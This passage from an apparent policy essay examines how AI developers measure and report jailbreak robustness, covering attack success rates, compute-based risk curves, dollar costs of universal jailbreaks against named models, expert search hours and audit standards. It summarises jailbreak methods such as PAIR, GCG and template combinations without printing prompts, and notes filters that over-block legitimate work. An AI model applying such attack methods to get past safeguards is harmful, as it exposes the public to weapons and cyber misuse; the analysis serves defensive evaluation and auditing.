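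OpenAI has also stopped relying on its models being too weak to do serious harm. Before it released Astra, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. It therefore increased its testing of the safeguards' robustness. This was the right response, because the more a model can do, the more its safety depends on *g*.

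The phrase "without safeguards" still needs a definition. Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place, but Mythos has the same refusal training as Fable and lacks only some of the filters. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version that has neither the refusal training nor the filters. A complete report would give results for the helpful-only version, the refusal-trained model without filters, and the finished product. Comparing each version with the next would show what refusal training and the filters contribute.

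Results for both forms of a model also show how much a safeguard lowers performance. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a test of ordinary command-line work because filters meant to block hacking interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's 2026 report on biological misuse makes seven recommendations, which GovAI groups under four principles:

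- *Comparability* (1 and 2): developers should test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results by category of biological risk, with the rate of mistaken refusals. They should also report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards.
- *Deployment* (3): developers should judge the safeguards separately for each major configuration.
- *Change over time* (4 and 5): developers should specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, and how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
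- *Legitimate science* (6 and 7): developers should give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight where they relax the model's restrictions.

The second recommendation covers both *g* and *c*, so it would settle most of the ambiguities in the cards above.

Shared benchmarks would help more with presence than with robustness. If every developer sent the same plain biology requests to its products, buyers could compare the refusal rates, which is impossible today. A shared set of jailbreaks would soon become a static test that developers could train against. For robustness, developers would do better to share the rules of the test, such as the attacker's access, the time allowed and the definition of success, and leave the choice of attacks open.

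Anthropic's recent releases show why GovAI wants reports on changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, two months after launching Fable 5, the company changed its biology filters so that they sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model. This helped patients and students with ordinary questions. But a filter that fires much less often may also miss more, and anyone relying on the June card would need a new robustness result to find out whether it does. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a card may describe the company's latest product for only about ten weeks.

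Developers also rarely say in advance what result would make them tighten the safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the newest model falls short of its next biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it.

GovAI admits that its recommendations are incomplete. Most current tests cover the model but not account checks or monitoring after release. GovAI sketches combined "safeguard levels" that would rate a whole deployment against different kinds of attacker. Such a level would be easier to use than 300 pages of results, provided that a strong monitoring score couldn't hide a filter that a novice can defeat.

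### What developers have reason to withhold

Some details would help attackers. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, and often afterwards. The exact threshold of a filter, or a list of subjects on which it performs badly, would save an attacker much of the search for a way past it. In biology, even the test questions can be hazardous. Publishing them would also spoil the test, because later models would be trained on them.

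Developers also have self-interested reasons to leave out detailed results, which expose them to lawsuits and bad headlines and help competitors copy their safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular omission. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Risk Report* (2026), but the report at least has a section on the scope of the redactions.

An auditor can judge a claim of robustness without most of the dangerous details. A red-team report needs to state facts such as what access the attackers had and how many hours they spent, and nobody could repeat the attack from these facts alone. Anthropic published nearly all of them for the hacking tests on Fable 5.1. It also described in general terms how Trajectory Labs got its partial successes, without printing the prompts.

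A better argument for withholding the budget is that attackers would learn which product to try first if one company reported that experts needed six hours to find a jailbreak and another reported 600. This risk is real, but attackers can often find out which products are weak by trying them or by asking each other. Within days of Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator had posted what was allegedly the product's system prompt. A hospital choosing between two such products has neither the skill nor the permission to test them for jailbreaks. A developer that finds a six-hour jailbreak could also fix it and repeat the test before publishing, so that the figure no longer reflects an unfixed vulnerability.

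Secrecy about whether a safeguard exists is harder to defend. Willison quotes a passage in the original Fable 5 card about measures that made Claude less effective when users asked for help developing advanced language models. His title refers to users not knowing when this was happening. Anthropic later changed the safeguard. An auditor who sent plain requests could have mistaken the weaker answers for the limits of the model's ability, so the card was the main evidence that the safeguard existed.

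When reporting is voluntary, a company that describes its tests in detail can look worse than one that doesn't. Critics can find much more to question in Anthropic's account of 74 hours and 11 possible breaks than in a bare statement that a model is "more robust". Requiring every developer to publish the same few facts about its attackers would remove this disadvantage.

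## How robustness can be measured separately

Even if every developer published who attacked its product and for how long, a buyer would still need a common measure to compare the results. Robustness relates an attacker's chance of success to a budget, as in the definition of *r*(𝒜, *b*). Testers can fix the budget and report how often attacks succeed, or fix a success rate and report the budget needed to reach it. Fixing the budget usually takes fewer resources. Fixing the success rate is more useful to a government worried about a particular kind of attacker, because it can compare the required budget with that attacker's resources.

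### The drop from plain to attacked scores

The simplest measure is how far a model's safety score falls when testers add jailbreaks to the same prompts. This measure is called the Resilience Gap, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives the first results for it. The jailbreaks used common methods such as role-playing, misdirection and encoding. Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. For five models that also accept images, the average fell by 25.27 points.

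The Resilience Gap isolates the effect of the attack because both halves of the test use the same harmful requests and the same automatic judge.

But an unsafe model can have a small gap, so readers also need the rates with and without a jailbreak. The gap can also be negative. Grok 4.1's would be about minus five points, because it answered fewer forbidden requests when testers added a jailbreak.

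Averaging over attacks can also hide a weakness. If a model withstands nine jailbreak methods completely and always fails against the tenth, its average safe rate under attack is 90%, and its gap is at most ten points. Yet an attacker who knows about the tenth method succeeds every time. MLCommons found that the same tactic worked very differently on different systems, so such a case is plausible. Testers could also report the gap for the most successful method.

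The type of attack also affects which model looks best. *Proprietary problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on the single-prompt ranking could pick the wrong product if the likely attacker would use several turns.

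Some measures combine ordinary and adversarial results in one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also counts whether models answer harmless requests, which the Resilience Gap leaves out. A combined score, like a checklist's total, can hide a serious weakness under attack, so readers also need the separate scores.

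### Success against computation

An attack success rate doesn't account for how much effort an attack takes. If attackers may try ten times, a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth both have a rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the success rate rises with the computation an attacker uses. The idea comes from cryptography, where the effort needed to break a system is called its *work factor*.

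Let *M* be the model, *π* the attack method and *λ* the number of attempts allowed on each harmful request. Over *N* trials, the *empirical risk* is the share that succeed within the limit:

*R̂*(*M*, *π*, *λ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[trial *i* succeeds within *λ* attempts],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Let *C̄*(*M*, *π*, *λ*) be the average computation per trial up to that limit, counting nothing after a success. Plotting *R̂* against *C̄* for increasing values of *λ* gives a *risk-compute curve*. The *compute to risk τ* is the point at which the curve first reaches a chosen level:

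*C*_τ(*M*, *π*) = min over *λ* of { *C̄*(*M*, *π*, *λ*) : *R̂*(*M*, *π*, *λ*) ≥ *τ* }.

With *τ* = 0.5, this is the average computation spent per request by the time half of the trials have succeeded. It counts as infinite if fewer than half succeed within the allowed attempts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate computation as about two operations per model parameter for each token a model reads or writes. An attack that sends a ready-made template needs little computation beyond the target's reply, whereas each step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings on the target.

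The most instructive result comes from comparing Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The table lists computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success within ten attempts, ordinary model | Success within ten attempts, safety-trained | Compute to 50% risk, ordinary model | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained |
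|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

After safety training, PAIR attacks succeeded less often and GCG attacks more often. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens that no person would write. Anyone who tested the new model with only one of these attacks would have missed that the training had opposite effects on the two.

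Attackers will choose whichever method needs the least compute. For both models that is the templates, and the compute they need to reach 50% risk rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, or about 16%. By this standard the training achieved little, even though it increased the compute PAIR needs by more than 40%. An auditor who wants one number from several curves should therefore take the lowest compute among the attacks that the attacker could use. GCG needs the model's parameters, so an attacker can use it against an open model but not directly against a hosted one.

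The curves also show patterns that a single rate omits. Under PAIR, the ordinary model was more robust than the safety-trained one when attackers had little computation, but less robust when they had more. In another experiment, the researchers found GCG strings on a very small model and used them against the larger Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%, so using more computation on the same method would probably have helped an attacker little.

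Later training can also weaken a safeguard. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, comes in versions saved after successive stages of training. Templates succeeded against 50% of requests after the stage in which the model learned from example answers. The success rate rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that tested robustness only after the first of these stages would have greatly overestimated the robustness of the model it released.

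Protection also varied by subject. For the safety-trained Qwen model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime. An average over all harmful requests could therefore overstate the model's protection against cybercrime.

Computation is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is overall. An A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so even the 189 trillion in the table would take less than a second at full speed. For models this small, access and skill matter more. The published totals are also better for comparing models than for estimating how much computation an attacker would need. By the paper's own formula, a single check by the judge model would take about 32 trillion operations, more than some of the totals.

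"Not reached" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because the tests stopped after ten steps of GCG, or 1,280 candidate strings, while the full search that Nasr and colleagues describe tries 256,000. None of the three attacks was adaptive, meaning built to defeat a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to lower the measured robustness.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

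FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison measures robustness in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These are 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of transforming the text, and six fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

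Each combination then went through three rounds of testing for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It had to succeed on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 in the domain. Combinations that passed the last round counted as universal jailbreaks.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
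|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked universally, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model and had to spread them evenly over the 23 framings, so someone who could concentrate on the best framings would presumably do better.

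The true counts may be higher. When people checked 600 replies, the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The judges also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so passing the threshold doesn't prove that an attacker would have got a working weapon.

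The $58 and $278 are averages, obtained by dividing the spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost for someone who stops at the first:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before a success.

They adjusted the last factor for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness. In this model, the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops those that do poorly, and confirms the rest on about a hundred. For Grok 4.5, the expected cost is over $14,000 for biology, but in the other four domains it ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks.

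The choice of formula can therefore change a price substantially. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts Grok's price for cyberattacks at $24, about a ninth of the price for an attacker who stops at the first success. It also describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information "across every domain we tested". But neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology against Grok 4.5, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain. Both formulas rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

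The figure of over $14,000 comes from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. If more than about three in every *n* candidates worked, at least one would probably have worked in a test of *n*, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least *n*/3. This gives a lower limit on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, the more precise figure in the technical report, an attacker would still have about a 10% chance of success after spending a tenth as much. The limit is also the same wherever no candidate worked, including for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to rank Claude against GPT.

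A larger problem is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The comparison is therefore weakest for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results don't rule out that an adaptive attacker might find a universal jailbreak for much less than $14,000. The low prices for the other two models are more reliable, since an adaptive attacker can also use the fixed attacks.

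Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also show why a report of a jailbreak's price has to state the configuration tested. With its production filters off, the model refused only 10.3% of OpenAI's fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks. FAR.AI attacked the product through its interface, with whatever protections OpenAI had added, and found no universal jailbreak for biology. The attacks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the product's resistance came from protections outside the model.

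Dollar figures leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, the red-teamer's pay, and the cost of replacing an account lost after a few suspicious requests. They also depend on what the developer charges for each query. If a company halved its prices, its product would become half as robust on this measure, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

### A checklist of attacks to withstand

FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same set of techniques. To meet it, a model must withstand "known or readily discoverable" attacks of these kinds well enough that none reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several defences for meeting the standard, including filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but do not require them.

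Under the Minimal Standard, a developer can use any safeguards, provided that the attacks fail. A developer could satisfy the usual checklist's requirement for an output filter with one that hardly works. An auditor who runs the attacks doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of its product.

Failing the standard is informative because the attacks are cheap and other companies' products already withstand them. Passing is much less informative, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI proposes that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. This would exclude products that anyone with $300 can jailbreak, and officials could still set stricter requirements where the stakes are higher.

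Developers will also train against a published list. Although 100 million combinations are too many to memorise, developers can teach a model to recognise the 67 ingredients. Training on known kinds of prompt injection gave no protection against an unfamiliar kind in a study by He and colleagues, so a pass could become weaker evidence as the list ages. FAR.AI plans to update the list. The standard also sets no limit on mistaken refusals, so a buyer needs a separate test with harmless questions.

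### Hours of expert work

Another measure of robustness is how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak, since people still find some failures that automated searches miss. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, for two models released six months apart, its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

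This measure includes the work of studying a safeguard and revising the attack, which FAR.AI's price leaves out. It is also easy to relate to a threat model. A casual attacker who knows the right tricks could carry out a ten-minute attack, while one that takes several hundred hours would require a team or a very determined individual.

However, one search is a small sample. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of work, a single seven-hour search is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The improvement between the two models is better supported than either model's average time. If they were equally hard to break and each figure came from one search, the second search would have only about a 2% chance of taking at least 42 times as long as the first.

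An unsuccessful search can also set a lower limit. On the same assumption, if experts find no jailbreak in *T* hours, the auditor can be 95% confident that the average time to find one is at least *T*/3. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1, which would give a limit of about 25 hours if one accepts Anthropic's view that none of the breaks counted. The assumption favors the developer, because experts learn as they work and may be more likely to find a jailbreak in the 75th hour than in the first.

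The number of hours needed to break a constraint also depends on the tester. Someone who broke the previous version may start with a method that nearly works, which an equally clever newcomer would lack. Access matters too, because testers who are told which filter blocked a message can avoid a lot of guessing. Two laboratories could therefore report very different times for the same product. To make the times comparable, they would have to report the testers' experience and access, and count person-hours so that a day's work by five people isn't recorded as one day of effort.

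The time it takes to find a jailbreak also differs from the time it takes to use it, since someone else can copy the method in seconds once an expert has written it down. And human hours may become a less meaningful measure as attackers automate the search. The 16 agents that Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini 4 Argon shared notes and worked in parallel, so a search that took them one hour might have taken a person weeks. For automated attacks, an auditor would also need to report the attacking model and the amount of computation used.

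### One attempt and a hundred

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt, using single messages and longer conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results are dated 17 November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds for chemical weapons is

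1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.24 = 76%.

After 50 attempts, an attacker would have a more than 50% chance of having succeeded at least once. For biological weapons, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 95%. A patient person can therefore usually break some products even when the success rate per attempt looks close to zero.

The number of attempts also changes how different two products look. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 5.7% for chemical weapons, about four times Astra's. Over ten independent attempts, the chances would be 44% for Neon and 13% for Astra. Over 100 they would be 99.7% and 76%, and over 1,000 both would be practically certain. Comparisons should therefore use a number of attempts that a real attacker could make. If a company bans accounts after ten suspicious messages, the ten-attempt figures are the relevant ones, at least for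 attackers who can't easily open new accounts.

But attempts are rarely independent. If attackers have a 14% chance per attempt on one-tenth of harmful requests and no chance on the rest, the average is still 1.4%. Someone who picks a request at random and tries it 100 times then has about a 10% chance of success, because repeated attempts don't help with the other nine-tenths. In general, if each attacker has a fixed chance of success but the chance differs between attackers, the 76% is too high for the group as a whole.

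The 76% figure could instead be too low if an attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next message, because the fiftieth attempt may then have a better chance of success than the first. The calculation illustrates what a small rate might imply and is not a forecast.

Results from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that attackers differ widely. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, someone who made only 25 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. People made more than 1,200 attempts each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, ever succeeded. Those who did averaged about 133 successes each.

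This may be partly because most people gave up after a few messages while a small group kept going. Skill probably varied too, and some models were much easier to break than others. In the newest contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whatever the causes, the average of 2.8% describes hardly any of the contestants. Testers could instead report the share of attackers who succeeded within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, which would avoid assuming that attempts are independent.

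### How bad is a jailbreak?

All of these measures count successes, but some matter much more than others. A jailbreak that makes a model swear could count the same as one that makes it write working ransomware. After the Fable 5 episode in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its CJS scale, which grades the severity of jailbreaks that involve hacking. Each level is several times as serious as the one below it.

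An assessor scores the jailbreak on each of the scale's four axes and adds the scores. For capability gain, the assessor compares the jailbreak with the tools attackers already have and scores it higher if it speeds up experts as well as helping novices. For breadth, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs. For discoverability, a public technique gets the maximum score, and one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

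If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records the lowest grade, CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum grade. The assessor can raise it, for instance because the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but can't lower it. This rule is useful when the assessor works for the developer, which has a reason to prefer a lower grade.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could have found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same behaviour today would rate CJS-0.

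That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the grade a poor measure of robustness. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Anthropic's product may add little to what attackers already have, and the jailbreak's grade falls even though the safeguard has failed just as completely. A secret technique can also score low on discoverability while a well-funded group is using it, and the score will jump if somebody posts the technique online.

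A product's robustness does not determine how severe its failures are. One product might resist 1,000 hours of attack and then yield to a jailbreak of the highest severity, while another might fail within minutes but reveal only what a library book contains. An auditor therefore needs separate measures of the effort a jailbreak takes and of its consequences. A developer that reports "no critical jailbreak" has supplied only part of the second.

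Industry has since moved towards a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system covers capability gains, scope and how easily someone can deploy the jailbreak. A common scale would let two companies describe the same failure in the same terms, although they could still disagree about the scores.

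### The Fable 5 episode

The US government had no such scale when it imposed export controls in response to the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, soon after the model's release on 9 June 2026. When the model returned, Anthropic announced that it was available to all users worldwide.

Export controls change who can reach a model (the class of attackers 𝒜) but not its safeguards. They are blunt, since they also keep out people who never intended to attack anything. Whether they were proportionate depends on facts that a success rate doesn't measure, such as how much the jailbreak added to hackers' existing tools and how many tasks it worked on. Anthropic argues that an agreed scale would let developers and governments discuss those facts in consistent terms. The company had an interest in a scale on which the jailbreak of its own model might look modest, but officials would also have benefited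 from a way to tell which reports were dangerous and which were only embarrassing.

The classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return dealt with one technique. To make other failures less likely, Anthropic relies partly on what it calls a "safety margin", which means that Fable 5's filters also block some requests that are probably harmless but look similar to dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider than for its earlier models, and accepts that it blocks some legitimate security work. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks. These reports can reveal weaknesses that the company's own testers missed, but their number is a bad measure of robustness. It may rise because the safeguards have become worse, or because the company is paying more people to look.

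## Whether audits should give two separate findings

An auditor who has measured a product's robustness could still fold the result into one verdict, such as "the safeguards are effective". Six AI companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, so somebody will soon have to decide what form such findings take. The argument for giving one finding on presence and another on robustness has four premises:

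1. People read audits to judge the risk from determined attackers.
2. The presence of a safeguard is a poor guide to its robustness.
3. Auditors need different evidence to establish presence and robustness.
4. When an auditor gives one merged verdict, the evidence that is easier to collect stands in for the evidence that is harder.

If all four are true, readers of merged verdicts will tend to overestimate how well products resist attack.

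### What readers want from an audit

Brundage and colleagues expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to rely on audits. They want auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Only some of these risks involve an attacker. A model that invents medical facts can do harm without one, and an auditor can judge a rule against doing so mostly from ordinary use. The premise about determined attackers therefore applies to rules against misuse and theft, but not to every rule.

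Even a weak safeguard against misuse stops people who give up easily. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot for forbidden help, 980 give up at the first refusal, and the other 20 keep trying until they succeed. The safeguard has stopped 98% of them. That prevents most of the harm if the rule is against writing insults about a classmate, but it may prevent very little if the rule is against helping with chemical weapons, because anyone willing to go to the trouble of buying the ingredients would probably be among the 20 who persisted.

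A school choosing a homework assistant may reasonably care most about the 980, while an insurer covering a catastrophe may care most about the 20. Audits therefore have reason to report whether safeguards are present, because even weak ones are useful, but that finding is not a substitute for one about robustness.

### How well presence predicts robustness

A failed test for presence predicts failure under attack, because an absent safeguard can't be robust, but a passed test predicts much less. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on OpenAI's refusal test for biology but badly against OpenAI's jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the defences they attacked.

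The two scores differ greatly in these results, but a plain-request test might still rank products in the right order, because careful developers probably do better than careless ones on both tests. If the two rankings matched closely, auditors could use the cheaper plain-request test and skip the expensive one.

One problem is that the leading products refuse nearly all plain requests, so they are hard to rank. If one product refuses 99% of plain requests and another refuses 99.5%, an auditor who sends 300 requests to each has about a one-in-three chance of finding a tie or the wrong order. Another problem is Goodhart's law, which says that once a metric becomes a target, people improve the metric instead of the thing it was supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues raise this as a danger for auditing in general. A developer could raise its plain-request score by training on similar requests,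 without making any attack harder.

### Why a robustness test can't replace a presence test

One argument for reporting only robustness is that a product that withstands every attacker must also refuse plain requests, which would make a separate finding on presence unnecessary.

This would be right if auditors could measure the best attacker's true chance of success. But attack tests give only a lower limit on it, so the presence finding may be the only part of the report that sets an upper limit on any failure rate.

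A red team also can't attack every product, but an auditor can send plain requests to all of them. This matters because Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, such as a preview for business partners or an internal tool with wider permissions. The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. An engineer may be able to switch on a missing filter in an afternoon, while fixing one that experts can evade may take months of research.

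### What a merged verdict can hide

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a three-week audit that found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This could be true because the model doesn't know enough, because it refuses plain requests, or because it keeps refusing when people try to bypass its constraints. The full report would presumably give the reason. A customer who saw only the conclusion couldn't tell whether it would still hold for next year's more knowledgeable model.

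A merged verdict also gives auditors a reason to rely on evidence of presence, which is cheaper to collect and harder for a client to dispute. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit may expect future work to depend on favourable findings. How often this would distort a verdict on safeguards is unknown, but wording the verdict as "effective" would not prevent it.

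An auditor could avoid the problem by passing only products that do well on both tests. A pass would then be useful if the auditor named the attacker and the budget, but a fail would be much less useful because it could mean either that a filter was missing or that experts got past it after 70 hours. The auditor would need both findings to apply this rule anyway, so publishing them separately would take almost no extra work.

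According to the trade association techUK (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute also did not intend its evaluations to give systems an overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems and payment terminals. Each evaluation starts from a *Security Target*, which describes the threats, the security functions the product must have, and the checks for those functions. It can describe attackers by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the standard's examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who copies confidential files from a company's network.

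The evaluators' manual, also part of the Common Criteria (2022), separates functional testing from vulnerability assessment. For functional testing, evaluators typically repeat some of the developer's tests and add their own, to find out whether the product behaves as specified. For vulnerability assessment, they look for weaknesses and attack the product in the role of someone with a stated *attack potential*. They rate each successful attack by adding up points for what it required:

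| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-made tools |

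An attack that scores up to 9 points requires Basic attack potential. The next grades are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19) and High (20–24). If a developer says its product resists Moderate attackers, a successful attack scoring 19 points or fewer refutes the claim. If only a stronger attacker could exploit a weakness, evaluators list it as a *residual vulnerability*, and the product can still pass.

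The manual's worked example shows how a security function can operate correctly and still be weak. A terminal requires a secret number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences, and locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess. But the count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without triggering the lock. If the user chose four digits, there are 5,026 possible numbers, and the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. A layman could do this without special equipment. The attack scores one point, too low for even a Basic rating, although the lock would pass a functional test.

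The same table can be applied to a chatbot. If the UK institute's experts needed no inside knowledge or special equipment for their ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks, both jailbreaks would score about six points, all for expertise. The table gives no points for time when an attack takes less than a day. Both models would therefore fail at the lowest grade, and the scores would not show the large improvement between them. Common Criteria evaluators can adjust the point values, which the manual describes as "not mathematically proven", to suit the technology. A version for AI would need finer steps for attacks that take less than a day.

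The Common Criteria also fit AI systems poorly in other ways. A developer can specify exactly when a terminal should lock, but not what counts as help with a chemical weapon. Evaluators also treat the Security Target's assumptions about a product's surroundings as true. If an AI developer assumed that every business customer keeps the developer's standard safety instructions in place, evaluators would not test that assumption. Publication of an attack also matters more for chatbots. An attack that took an expert a month to devise may score ten points, but once the wording is online, a layperson can repeat it in a minute, which scores zero.

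Europe still uses this approach. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a technical specification, explains how to apply the Common Criteria's vulnerability assessment. It also repeats two levels from EU law. Products at the "substantial" level should minimise the risk from attackers with limited skills and resources, and products at the "high" level should minimise the risk from attackers with significant skills and resources. An audit with a scale like this could credit a filter that stops only amateurs without implying that it stops experts.

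### Safes rated by minutes of attack

Safe makers also state how strong an attack their products can withstand. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) covers safes with combination locks and classifies them by the attacks they resist. A TL-15 safe resists tools, a TRTL-30 resists tools and cutting torches, and a TXTL-60X6 also resists explosives. The ending "X6" means the test covers the body of the safe as well as the door.

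The number is how many minutes the safe must withstand the attack. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that this is net working time, counted only while the tools are touching the safe, so a real burglary would take longer. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, two people carry out the attack in every TL test. The label therefore gives the type of attack, the time and number of people allowed, and the part of the safe under attack, but it doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open.

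A European standard, adopted in Malaysia as *Secure storage units* (Standards Malaysia, 2014), also measures operating time and converts it into a resistance value. It has separate tests and designations for explosives, gas and core drilling, so readers can tell when a unit hasn't been tested with explosives, even if it did well against hand tools. The Malaysian edition adds an annex on safe grades and insurance ratings.

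Fifteen minutes of resistance can be enough for a safe because a burglar has to work on the premises, where a guard or the police may arrive. Someone attacking a chatbot can work at home for months unless the developer notices and closes the account. A burglar also has to break into each safe separately, whereas a universal jailbreak works on every copy of the product. A robustness rating for AI should therefore state how easily other people could reuse a successful attack, as well as how long the testers took to find it.

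### The auditor's confidence

In the EU's definitions, a higher assurance level means that the product faces stronger attackers. Brundage and colleagues use the term differently, for how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can do | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions through an API with the filters on or off, and read some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
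| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Remove every safeguard, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
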